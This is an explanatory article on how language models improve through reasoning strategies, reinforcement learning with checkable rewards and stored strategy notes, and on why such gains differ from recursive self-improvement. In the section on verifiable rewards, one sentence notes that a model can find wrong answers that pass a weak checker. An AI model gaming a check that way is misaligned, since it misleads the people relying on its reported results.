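# Capability gains from learned reasoning strategies and what they imply for self-improvement

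## What it means to learn a reasoning strategy while the objective stays fixed

A reasoning strategy is a method for solving problems that can be reused across subjects, such as splitting a task into subgoals or working backward from the desired result. People learn such strategies at school and in research, and AI systems can learn them too. A language model can become able to solve more problems by learning better strategies, while its developers keep rewarding exactly what they rewarded before. These gains matter for forecasts of AI progress because a strategy learned on mathematics might also help with other work, including building better AI.

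### Pólya's strategies

The best-known catalogue of reasoning strategies is George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945). Pólya, a Hungarian-born mathematician who taught at Stanford, wrote a list of questions for a person stuck on a problem and a short dictionary of the methods behind them. Five of those methods come up again and again in work on AI:

- Reformulation restates a problem in another form that has the same correct answers. "Find where this line meets the parabola with focus F and directrix d" becomes "find a point on this line equally far from F and d."
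- Generalization means solving a broader or stronger problem in order to solve the given one. To find a plane through a given line that halves an octahedron, ask the same about any solid with a center of symmetry. It is then plain that the plane should go through the center.
- An auxiliary problem is a different problem that one solves first because its solution or method helps. For x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, set y = x² and solve y² − 13y + 36 = 0. That gives y = 4 or 9, so x is ±2 or ±3.
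- Decomposition splits a problem into parts. To place the top corner of a triangle with a known base, height and top angle, draw all the points at the right height, then all the points that give the right angle, and see where the two curves cross.
- Working backward starts from the goal. To fetch exactly six quarts of water with a four-quart and a nine-quart pail, notice that a full large pail must lose three quarts. That works if the small pail already holds one quart, and 9 − 4 − 4 = 1.

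The categories overlap (the substitution y = x² is close to a reformulation), and every method has drawbacks. Pólya warns that time spent on an auxiliary problem may be wasted, and that a careless restatement can lose some true solutions or introduce false ones.

### A stronger claim that is easier to prove

Generalization is the oddest item on the list because it means doing more than the task requires. A small theorem shows how it can help. The task is to prove that the sum S(n) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n.

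The obvious tool is mathematical induction: check the claim for the first n, then show that whenever it holds for some n it also holds for n + 1. So suppose S(n) < 2. Adding the next term gives

S(n+1) = S(n) + 1/(n+1)² < 2 + 1/(n+1)²

and the proof is stuck, because the bound has crept above 2. The assumption allows S(n) to sit a hair below 2, in which case the next term would push the sum over. Bogomolny, in *An Inequality*, puts the trouble down to the right-hand side: the sum grows with n and the 2 does not.

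The remedy is to prove something stronger, namely that S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n. A set of University of Washington course answers starts this version at n = 1, where both sides equal 1. For the step from n to n + 1, note that

1/n − 1/(n+1) = 1/(n(n+1)) > 1/(n+1)²

Therefore

S(n+1) ≤ 2 − 1/n + 1/(n+1)² < 2 − 1/n + 1/n − 1/(n+1) = 2 − 1/(n+1)

which is the stronger claim for n + 1. Since 2 − 1/n is always below 2, the original theorem follows. The stronger claim demands more at n + 1, but it also lets the prover assume more at n, and here the extra assumption is worth more than the extra demand.

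Pólya calls this the inventor's paradox: "The more ambitious plan may have more chances of success." He says that inventing the more ambitious problem is most of the work, and that the rest is often routine. The move is a strategy rather than a trick because it can be reused on problems other than this sum. Cut the Knot's *Inventor's Paradox* lists several other inequalities it works on, including 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 · ... · 99/100 < 1/10.

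### Facts, time and goals

Someone stuck on the direct induction may already know every fact in the successful proof, which uses only induction and the subtraction of fractions. The mathematician Ian Stewart, in a 1990 foreword to Pólya's *How to Solve It*, writes that Pólya thought students in general had this problem, in that they knew enough mathematics but could not direct their thinking along fruitful lines.

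Stewart also reports that coaches for the International Mathematical Olympiad found that students did not learn to solve problems by following Pólya's advice, and that programmers of the time found that computers could not use it either. Stewart answers that a general strategy needs plenty of knowledge to work on and has to be developed into a family of narrower tactics. For example, "try a special case" means trying n = 1, 2, 3 for a sum, but perhaps a prime n for a question about divisibility. When there are several hundred tactics, choosing among them becomes a separate skill. Strategy is therefore distinct from knowledge, but of little use without it.

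More computing time does not help a solver that only repeats the direct induction, because "S(n) < 2" does not contain the information the inductive step needs. Time does help a solver that tries different approaches, and a long enough search might find the bound 2 − 1/n. An experiment that credits a gain to strategy therefore has to compare systems that had the same amount of computation, or the gain may come from extra attempts.

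A new strategy does not imply a new goal. The person who proves the stronger claim S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n is still trying to show that S(n) is below 2.

### The objective and the policy

In machine learning this separation of means from goal has an exact form. A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to compute how likely each possible next fragment of text is. Sampling from those probabilities again and again produces an answer. Write θ for the weights, x for a problem and y for the text the model produces in reply. The model's policy, π_θ(y | x), is the probability of producing y when the problem is x. A reward function R scores the reply, and training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward

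J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where the average runs over problems x from the training set and replies y sampled from the policy. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the objective in nearly this form, with a reference answer inside the reward. The weights enter the formula in a single place, through the policy that generates y. Training changes θ, and with it the policy, while R stays put. This is the sense in which the objective is fixed.

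Suppose a model faces many problems like the one about S(n). In 90% of its attempts it tries direct induction and always fails; in 10% it strengthens the claim first, and half of those attempts succeed. Its expected reward, at one point per correct proof, is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If training shifts the proportions so that the model strengthens the claim 80% of the time, the expected reward rises to 0.40. The model knows no more algebra than before and the reward function is the same. In general, for one family of problems,

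J(θ) = Σ p(s) · q(s)

where p(s) is how often the model uses strategy s and q(s) is how often an attempt using s earns the reward. Training can raise either factor, and a higher score alone does not reveal which one moved.

Developers often add a second term to the objective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a penalty that grows as the trained model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model. The penalty's formula also stays the same throughout training, so the objective still counts as fixed.

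### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the evidence on learned strategies comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training by trial and reward where a program decides the reward. In one round, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the training system draws a question, the model writes several candidate solutions, and a checker gives each one a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if not. The system then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The checker can compare a final answer in mathematics with a known one, run a formal proof through proof-checking software, or run tests on code.

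The older alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the score. A checking program costs less to run and always gives the same answer the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that flattery does not work on it, though a model can still find wrong answers that pass a weak check. Checking programs also suit a narrower range of tasks, and they mostly can't judge, for instance, whether a reply is helpful.

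The checker usually grades only the final answer. In the setup that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a final answer, and the reward depends on the answer alone. A strategy appears in the chain of thought as a sentence proposing, for example, a stronger claim or an easier case. The checker doesn't grade that sentence directly, but training makes it more common if it tends to come before correct answers.

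If every attempt at a problem fails, however, every attempt earns 0, and the rewards don't show which came closest to succeeding. The model also can't earn a reward for a strategy it never tries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes exploration as the main difficulty because the signal is clean but successes may be rare.

### Counting success over many attempts

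Because models sample their replies, the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines the quantity underneath it, the probability p that a single sampled reply to a given problem is correct. With independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance per attempt has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

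In practice nobody knows p. The usual procedure is to sample n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. Putting c/n in place of p in the simpler formula would give an estimate that is too low on average. Benchmark scores average the result over all the problems.

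Pass@1 measures how often a model solves a problem on a single attempt, while pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training raises a model's pass@1 on a problem from 2% to 60%, users see a large improvement, even though the model could already find the answer given enough attempts. A high pass@64 is little help to a user who can't tell which of the 64 answers is right. Researchers call the set of problems that a model can solve at least once in very many attempts its reasoning boundary. They disagree about how far reinforcement learning moves that boundary beyond that of the base model, meaning the model before that training.

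### Where a strategy can be kept

Training stores a reasoning strategy in a model's weights, but a strategy can also be stored outside them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes what is stored in the weights from memory in the surrounding software, which can change while the model stays frozen.

Strategy notes, one kind of outside memory, are written advice drawn from earlier attempts. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes a design in which a component examines a failed attempt, works out the cause and writes a short lesson. When a similar task comes up, the system finds the lesson and places it in front of the model's input. The policy becomes π_θ(a | s, m, L), the probability of action a in situation s with memory m and lesson L. The lesson changes the model's behavior without changing its parameters θ.

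A strategy can also be part of the program around the model, often called a harness or scaffold. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studies a loop in which an agent must choose each round whether to try a new approach, refine the current solution or repair a failed one. Another component picks relevant notes, the model writes a solution, an evaluator runs it, and a further component can record lessons. Restricting the agent to these three options is itself a strategy, and it applies whatever the notes contain.

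Strategies can move between these places. *ENGRAM* (2026) trains stored experience into the weights, and permits deleting the outside records only after comparing the updated model without them to the original model with them. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) reports that a model too weak to interpret its feedback can write misleading notes, which makes moving strategies from notes into the weights attractive.

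### Why better performance is not yet recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, each gain in an AI system makes it better at producing the next. *Reglos* (2026), following earlier work by Duan and colleagues, describes it as an autonomous closed loop whose changes persist and alter later improvement. Most systems described as "self-improving" fail to meet the last condition.

*EvoAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade that keeps a user profile, a long-term memory and a set of skills, and serves the user better as these grow. The paper acknowledges that the instructions and logic the assistant uses to review its experience and update that store never change.

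A system can keep getting better at its tasks over many rounds of improvement while the gain from each round stays level or shrinks. Self-improvement is recursive only if earlier gains make later ones larger than they would otherwise have been. A saved note on how to write more useful notes could have this effect, whereas a saved note on how to prove inequalities improves later proofs.

The same goes for a model that learns through reinforcement learning to strengthen its claims. It proves more theorems, but people still choose the problems, write the checker and design the training method, and the model's progress doesn't improve any of these. For the model to improve its own training, its skill would have to carry over to that work, where a good idea may take weeks of experiments to confirm and often no program can mark the result right or wrong.

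## What theory says a better strategy can add

How much a strategy can add depends on the problem, and a little arithmetic shows how wide the range is.

### Fewer paths to search

Suppose a problem takes 12 steps to solve, with 10 choices at each step, and only one of the 10¹² possible paths works. A solver who can check only the final answer may have to try all of them. Now suppose the solver knows two milestones, after steps 4 and 8, and can check whether it has reached each one. Each stretch of four steps has 10⁴ paths, so the solver needs at most 3 × 10⁴ tries. That is about 33 million times fewer, even though the solver is no better at any single step.

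Milestones reduce the number of tries only if the solver can check each stretch before starting the next. A solver who learns only at the end whether all three stretches were right still faces 10⁴ × 10⁴ × 10⁴ combinations. With a check at each milestone, the tries for each stretch are added instead of multiplied. The milestones also have to lie on a path that works, and finding them must not take too many tries. A solver who guesses at milestones and spends 30,000 tries on each wrong guess still has a large advantage after a million wrong guesses, but none after 33 million.

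Working backward from the goal as well as forward from the start can greatly reduce the number of paths to search, even without milestones. If each step has 10 choices in either direction, searching six steps from each end gives 2 × 10⁶ paths in total, compared with 10¹² for searching all twelve steps forward. The solver then looks for a place where a forward path meets a backward one. This requires a goal definite enough to start from and enough memory to hold one set of paths.

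Real checks make mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out how accurate they have to be. In the procedure they analyze, a model attempts one step, a check accepts or rejects the result, and after a rejection the model tries again, up to R times. Let N be the number of steps, ρ the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong. The chance of finishing with every step correct is then at least

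[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

Extra retries shrink ρ^R but don't reduce α, the share of accepted results that are wrong. In the worst case, finishing 100 steps with 95% reliability requires that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 accepted results be wrong, and finishing 1,000 steps requires fewer than about 1 in 20,000. If the check rejects half of all attempts and 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong, a limit of 12 tries per step gives at least a 95.6% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, with fewer than 200 attempts on average. Liu and colleagues note that a system that can go back and repair its errors could use a weaker check. Their experiments used a different procedure, so the guarantee remains untested.

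### Errors over many steps

A solver with a complete plan still has to carry it out. If each of ten steps succeeds 50% of the time, all ten succeed about 0.1% of the time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed about 35% of the time. The success rate of each step has less than doubled, but the whole task is about 350 times more likely to succeed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to s. With accuracy p at each step, the length is

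H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 90% accuracy per step, the odds of completing a task are even at about 7 steps. With 99% accuracy they are even at about 69 steps, and with 99.9% at about 693. Each gain in accuracy looks small on a test of single steps but makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that no error can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues found that real models violate the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named a word at each turn, and asked for a running total, so the task required no planning or knowledge from training. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, made almost no mistakes on the first turn, yet its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted more mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made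 more mistakes later. Models that reasoned in a chain of thought did not have this problem. Thinking before answering is itself a strategy, and here it raised the accuracy of individual steps.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula can also be too pessimistic. In practice, the most common answer among several attempts at a problem is often right, because many errors vary from one attempt to the next while the correct answer recurs. If errors piled up uniformly, the attempts would all fail.

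Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting of this kind on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh call to the model proposed each move from the current position and the move just made, and the system accepted a move once it led every rival by k votes. If a single vote is right with probability p and there is one rival, the chance of choosing the right move is

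p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has essentially no chance of completing a million moves without voting. By this formula, requiring a lead of three votes for each move gives about a 34% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The actual system required a lead of three and made no mistakes. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with an error rate much lower than 1%.

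Meyerson and colleagues also calculated that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call, because two attempts at a long sequence seldom agree on every move. Splitting the work into small pieces makes voting affordable. But the researchers chose the split themselves and wrote a winning strategy for the puzzle into every prompt. The run therefore shows how much a modest model can do with a decomposition it is given, but not whether a model could find one.

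### Can sharper steps amount to a new ability?

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to reinforcement learning. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of its attempts, so a researcher who samples 128 attempts will usually see none succeed. If training raises accuracy on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its attempts. It then appears to have gained a new ability, though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already get right some of the time.

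To test this, Wang and colleagues invented notation for four algebraic systems, one of them based on the rotations of a Rubik's Cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average rate among those that reached this threshold was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps correlated with its accuracy on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

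Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they define capability by what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. Their conclusion depends heavily on this definition. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 99% chance of finding the answer at least once in 2,000 attempts, so a researcher who allowed that many would say it had the ability all along. Researchers have used pass@k experiments to study this dispute on real mathematics problems. The test also required little strategy, because an expression with five operations already shows the solver what to calculate, while much of the difficulty of a hard proof lies in finding the steps.

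Training also made the models worse at some things they used to do well, which Wang and colleagues call capability erosion. This can happen because the objective rewards average success. If the success rate on one problem falls from 90% to 60% while another rises from 20% to 80%, the average still rises from 55% to 70%. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had mastered before training, while the Qwen models declined much less.

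*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a case where multiplying the accuracies of individual steps fails to predict accuracy on the whole task. Qu trained three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly when asked for one at a time. Multiplying those accuracies predicts near-perfect results on sequences of two to four operations, but no model solved any held-out sequence in 64 attempts. Qu then applied reinforcement learning on sequences to these models and to versions first trained on 100 worked sequences.

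| Model | Worked sequences studied | Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Gemma improved without worked sequences because it had a few lucky successes to learn from. Before training, it solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. The Qwen models earned no reward and learned nothing. This fits a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues, described in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

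These are toy tasks and very small models, but the Qwen failures show that the product of step accuracies leaves out the chance that the model puts the right steps together at all. A reasoning strategy mainly affects that chance, and when it is close to zero, making each step more accurate can't compensate.

### Why no strategy is best everywhere

A strategy that helps with algebra might do nothing for chemistry, and a theorem supports this concern. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Here, a problem is a function that assigns a score to each of a finite set of candidates, and a search method is a rule for picking the next untried candidate given the scores so far.

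Three candidates that can each score 0 or 1 are enough to see why. There are eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a method tries first, it scores 1 in four of them. Whichever it tries next, it scores 1 in exactly half of the problems still consistent with the first result, and the same holds for the last. The scores already seen carry no information about the scores to come, so a clever rule has nothing to use. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any sequence of scores d after m tries,

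Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible f. A method that always moves toward higher scores is no better at finding the maximum, on this average, than one that always moves toward lower scores.

Most of the functions in that average are noise, in which similar candidates have unrelated scores. The problems people care about have patterns, and Wolpert and Macready describe a method's performance as its alignment with the problems it meets. They add that the method has to reflect the particular structure of those problems, so the presence of some structure isn't enough. Training on many problems is one way to achieve this alignment.

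The theorem does not directly cover the search with milestones. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which uses partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates, and a check at step 4 uses partial solutions too. But milestones only help with problems that have them. Similarly, decomposition works where the parts of a problem interact weakly, and trying small cases works where small cases resemble large ones. A strategy is "general" if the structure it relies on occurs in many subjects. How many subjects have that structure is an empirical question, and Wolpert and Macready warn against extrapolating from success on a few sample problems.

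### Problems that thinking alone can't settle

Some answers follow from what the solver already has. The axioms of mathematics determine whether a proposed proof is valid, and a precise specification determines whether a program does what it should. A solver can find the answers to such problems by thinking alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains how the solver can gain information this way. It defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power, for whom computation can create new information. For example, 8,633 has only one prime factorization, but most people learn something when they work out that it is 89 × 97.

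Whether a new drug damages the liver is a different kind of question. Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, make all the existing data D equally probable. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = P(H₁) / P(H₂)

so the data leave the odds exactly where they were, and a better reasoner with the same data is no closer to knowing which is true.

A better strategy can still reduce the number of observations needed. Suppose a machine has one fault with 1,000 possible causes. Testing the causes one by one could take 999 tests, while tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes need only 10. No strategy can guarantee an answer with 9 yes-or-no tests, since 9 results can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 causes. If a test takes a week, running several side by side saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tests.

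Much practical work involves both kinds of question. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine is correct, but usually has to measure how fast it runs on a particular chip.

### Self-training as sharpening

If computation can create useful information, a model might improve by training on its own answers. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give a theory of why this could help, even though self-training can't add information that the model doesn't already contain. They propose that models often judge answers better than they produce them, and that training can use that judgment to make good answers more common. They call this sharpening.

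In the simplest version, a model's rating of an answer is the probability it assigns to the whole text. Suppose a model begins with approach A 60% of the time and then splits evenly among five answers, so each has a probability of 12%. The other 40% of the time, it begins with approach B and always gives the same answer. Choosing the more likely opening leads to A, but the most likely complete answer comes from B, at 40%. Real answers have far too many possible continuations to compare them all. Sharpening does part of that search during training, so that the model afterward gives its highest-rated answers directly.

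The answer a model rates highest may not be correct. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the rate at which true performance changes as a model sharpens, which depends on the covariance between the model's own rating and the true reward. Sharpening helps while the model tends to rate correct answers higher, and hurts if it tends to rate them lower.

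Experiments are consistent with this account. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on a model's confidence with rewards based on agreement among its answers. Under both, performance rose and later fell, and the timing of this collapse depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. Training on small, specialized datasets avoided the collapse. Rewards based on outside checks kept improving performance, though He and colleagues call that evidence preliminary.

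Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, using one training framework and changing the reward. One version of Qwen2.5-3B was rewarded for answers that the original model considered probable (sharpening), and another for correct answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint and then collapsed to 19.6%, while the second finished at 66.9%. Part of the problem with rewarding probable answers is that short answers tend to have higher probability, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. With a stronger model and harder contest problems, rewarding correct answers beat every form of sharpening they tried.

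The limit Huang and colleagues describe therefore applies to a model that relies only on its own judgments. Each verdict from an outside checker can correct a judgment the model would otherwise reinforce.

### What the arithmetic needs from experiments

All these calculations need numbers that theory can't provide. The search example assumes that the solver has good milestones, but only a test on unfamiliar problems can show how often a model proposes them. An error rate of 1 in 2,000 among accepted steps is plausible when software checks a formal proof, but it isn't a safe assumption when one language model reviews another's informal argument.

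Theory also can't show whether a trained model improved by choosing better approaches or by carrying them out more accurately. Separating the two requires experiments that hold one fixed, for instance by giving the model an approach and measuring how accurately the model carries it out. It is even harder to predict whether an approach learned in mathematics will help in a subject with a different structure, so researchers have to test the trained model in that subject.

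## Experiments that give strategies to a model without retraining it

Researchers can test the effect of a strategy by freezing a model's weights and changing only the text or tools the model receives. If the model then solves more problems, the improvement comes from what they supplied, which may include more than strategy. A note can contain a formula as well as advice, and an elaborate procedure may help only by giving the model more attempts.

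### Rewriting the problem

Reformulation is the easiest strategy to test this way, because the researcher can reformulate the problem before the model starts. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models solved original and rewritten versions of problems in mathematics, logic and coding.

They called a rewrite legal if it met four conditions:

- It keeps every fact, quantity and assumption needed to understand the problem.
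- It keeps the same goal and constraints, adding and dropping none.
- It has the same correct answers, in the same format.
- It gives away no part of the solution.

A language model wrote the rewrites without access to the answers. Automatic rules, a second model and human auditors then checked them. Two people separately judged 240 of the rewrites and agreed on 95% of them.

There were three kinds of rewrites. Decomposition listed the subgoals implied by the problem without solving them. Typed reformulation presented the task as a different kind of reasoning. For example, it turned a command to add an item to a list into a question about what the list should look like afterward. Concept reduction removed story detail at three levels, the last of which made the problem nearly symbolic.

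Eight models tried 1,064 problems, answering the original statement and each rewrite once, always with the same instruction to reason step by step. On the original statements they scored between 42.5% and 63.6%, with an average of 56.0%. Zhang and colleagues then counted a problem as solved if the model got either the original or any of its rewrites right. By this measure the models scored between 80.0% and 86.4%, and gained 27.6 percentage points on average.

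### How much of the gain is hindsight

The second score overstates the benefit of rewriting, because it uses the best version of each problem, chosen after the answers are graded, and a user can't choose that way. Like pass@k, it rises with the number of tries. A model with an independent 25% chance of solving each of six versions would solve at least one 82% of the time. Some of the logic problems have only two possible answers, valid or invalid, and on those, guessing at random on all six versions would give at least one right answer 98% of the time.

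Zhang and colleagues ran controls for this on one model, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| What counts as solving a problem | GPT-4o-mini's score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the original | 43.7% |
| Any of three attempts at the original | 50.3% |
| Any of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five ordinary paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or any rewrite from the three families | 76.0% |

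Ordinary paraphrases produced about half of the 32-point gain, which leaves about 16 points for the structured rewrites. That is still a large effect, but GPT-4o-mini may be an unusual case. Decomposition supplied only one rewrite per problem, so its score involves no hindsight. It raised accuracy by 19.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and by an average of 2.4 points for the other seven models, one of which, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7 points.

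### Choosing the rewrite

No family of rewrites helped on every type of problem. On classification problems, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points and typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6. Concept reduction added 33.7 points on problems that require an explanation, while typed reformulation did best on optimization, design and verification. Where a family had several rewrites, these figures again count the best of them, and picking the best in hindsight inflates the gains but can't explain the losses.

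One failure shows how a permitted rewrite can mislead a model. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered the original question, which asked how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. Typed reformulation turned this into something like a policy evaluation, and the model then missed a clue about what would have happened otherwise and answered incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues used another 1,064 problems to test how well GPT-4o could choose in advance whether to rewrite each problem, and how. Given only a description of the three families, it rewrote 208 problems, and accuracy on those fell by 5.6 points. In a second setup, GPT-4o also had a table showing which family had worked for which type of problem in the first set, and a filter discarded poor rewrites. It rewrote 199 problems, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points. Random choices in the same proportions, with the same filter,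 raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, so most of the improvement came from the table.

The rule raised scores by only 2.0 points across the whole test set, because it left more than 80% of the problems unchanged. The benefit went mainly to weaker models. On the rewritten problems, the small Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points and GPT-5-mini gained 2.0. Both sets of problems came from the same eight benchmarks, so the table might be less useful in a new subject.

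Choosing the strategy is the hard part. GPT-4o could read a description of each kind of rewrite, yet its unaided choices did more harm than the filtered random ones. Training on Pólya's strategies is one way a model might learn to choose better. If the weights are frozen, guidance has to come from outside the model, as it did here from a record of what had worked before.

### What mathematics teaching suggests

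Researchers studying human students ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, began from the intuition that students could learn to use Pólya's strategies if they had the right kinds of help. TECFA's *Mathematical Problem Solving (A. Schoenfeld)* summarizes the four requirements in his 1985 book on mathematical problem solving: knowledge of mathematics, strategies, control (deciding when to use which knowledge and strategies), and a helpful set of beliefs about what mathematics is.

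Control mattered because unsuccessful problem solvers tended to pick an approach quickly and stay with it while getting nowhere. Schoenfeld describes this pattern in looking back on the research of the 1970s and early 1980s, and writes that good problem solvers watched their own progress and changed direction when they had to. Mr Barton Maths, a website for teachers, summarizes research in which coaching students while they worked helped them monitor themselves better.

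Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010), in *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*, found little evidence that teaching general strategies improves mathematics, but many randomized experiments showing that beginners learn more from studying a worked example than from spending the same time solving an equivalent problem. Schoenfeld replied that they had set up "a straw man" by treating general problem solving as an alternative to mathematics, according to Hake (2010), in *Latest Doceamus against inquiry-based learning*. In physics, however, Reif, Larkin and Brackett taught students a general method for understanding a new law or definition and a simple problem-solving strategy, and reported that the skills carried over to other subjects.

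The worked-example experiments are strong evidence about beginners, but they don't show that strategies are useless to people who know the subject. A worked example also contains a strategy, along with the knowledge needed to carry it out, so the disagreement is partly about whether to teach the strategy separately.

Models can also use worked examples. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let frozen models write and run code, and gave them two of their own past solutions to imitate. For each kind of task, a model wrote six solutions to each of five practice problems. The researchers tried the better solutions as examples on the other practice problems and kept the two that helped most. This selection would tend to remove solutions that were right by luck or through a trick that worked only once.

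DeepSeek V3 averaged 39.6% over eight kinds of task on its own and 47.3% with the code tool. Two examples selected for being correct raised this to 59.6%, and two selected for helping with other problems raised it to 67.2%. DeepSeek R1, which the same company made from V3 by reinforcement learning, scored 54.7% without the tool. On contest mathematics, R1 was still far ahead, at 70.6% to 40.0%. Most of V3's extra gain from examples selected for helping with other problems came from a single number puzzle, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same average with either kind of example.

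### Strategy notes from past solutions

A worked solution is long, and much of it applies only to the problem it solves. Strategy notes are meant to keep just the reusable part.

*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) had a model write such notes for itself. The model first solves a problem. It then gets its solution back, with instructions to criticize it and look for steps that would help on other problems. It turns the critique into short notes, each with a name and an instruction. One called "systematic_counting" recommends counting possibilities digit by digit, without overlap, to avoid missing cases or counting them twice.

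The notes went into a handbook, and the system looked up relevant ones for each new problem. When problems had topic labels, it gave the model the notes on the same topic. For the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, the handbook held 1,457 notes drawn from 60 old questions. The system converted each note and the new question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gave the model the 40 notes whose lists were closest to the question's.

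With the handbook, two open models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and were about as accurate as before or better. When the models were allowed plenty of tokens for reasoning, the notes mostly shortened the reasoning and added few correct answers. Some of the notes also contained facts, such as how to divide by a fraction, so not all of the saving can be attributed to strategy.

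In another experiment, a model wrote notes on 16 short attempts at a problem and then tried that problem again. Its accuracy was up to 10% higher than when it criticized and revised one earlier attempt. The comparison favors the notes, because they drew on 16 attempts instead of one. The model also wrote more text when it had the notes.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, built a far larger library, from 93,000 mathematics problems. A strong model condensed each solution into a card with five entries: when the advice applies, what to do, what to avoid, what to check and what could go wrong. If the solution had failed, the card described the mistake and how to fix it. For a new mathematics problem, a keyword search supplied the best-matching card. For coding problems, a search by keywords and meaning supplied five cards from a separate library.

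| Model | Mathematics accuracy, without and with cards | Change in tokens written | Coding accuracy, without and with cards | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.8%, 95.5% | −18.5% | 72.0%, 71.7% | −15.5% |
| Doubao Seed | 95.1%, 94.9% | −59.1% | 63.6%, 64.4% | −10.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7%, 93.7% | −22.4% | 54.2%, 58.3% | +1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6%, 61.4% | −20.6% | 22.0%, 24.4% | −33.9% |

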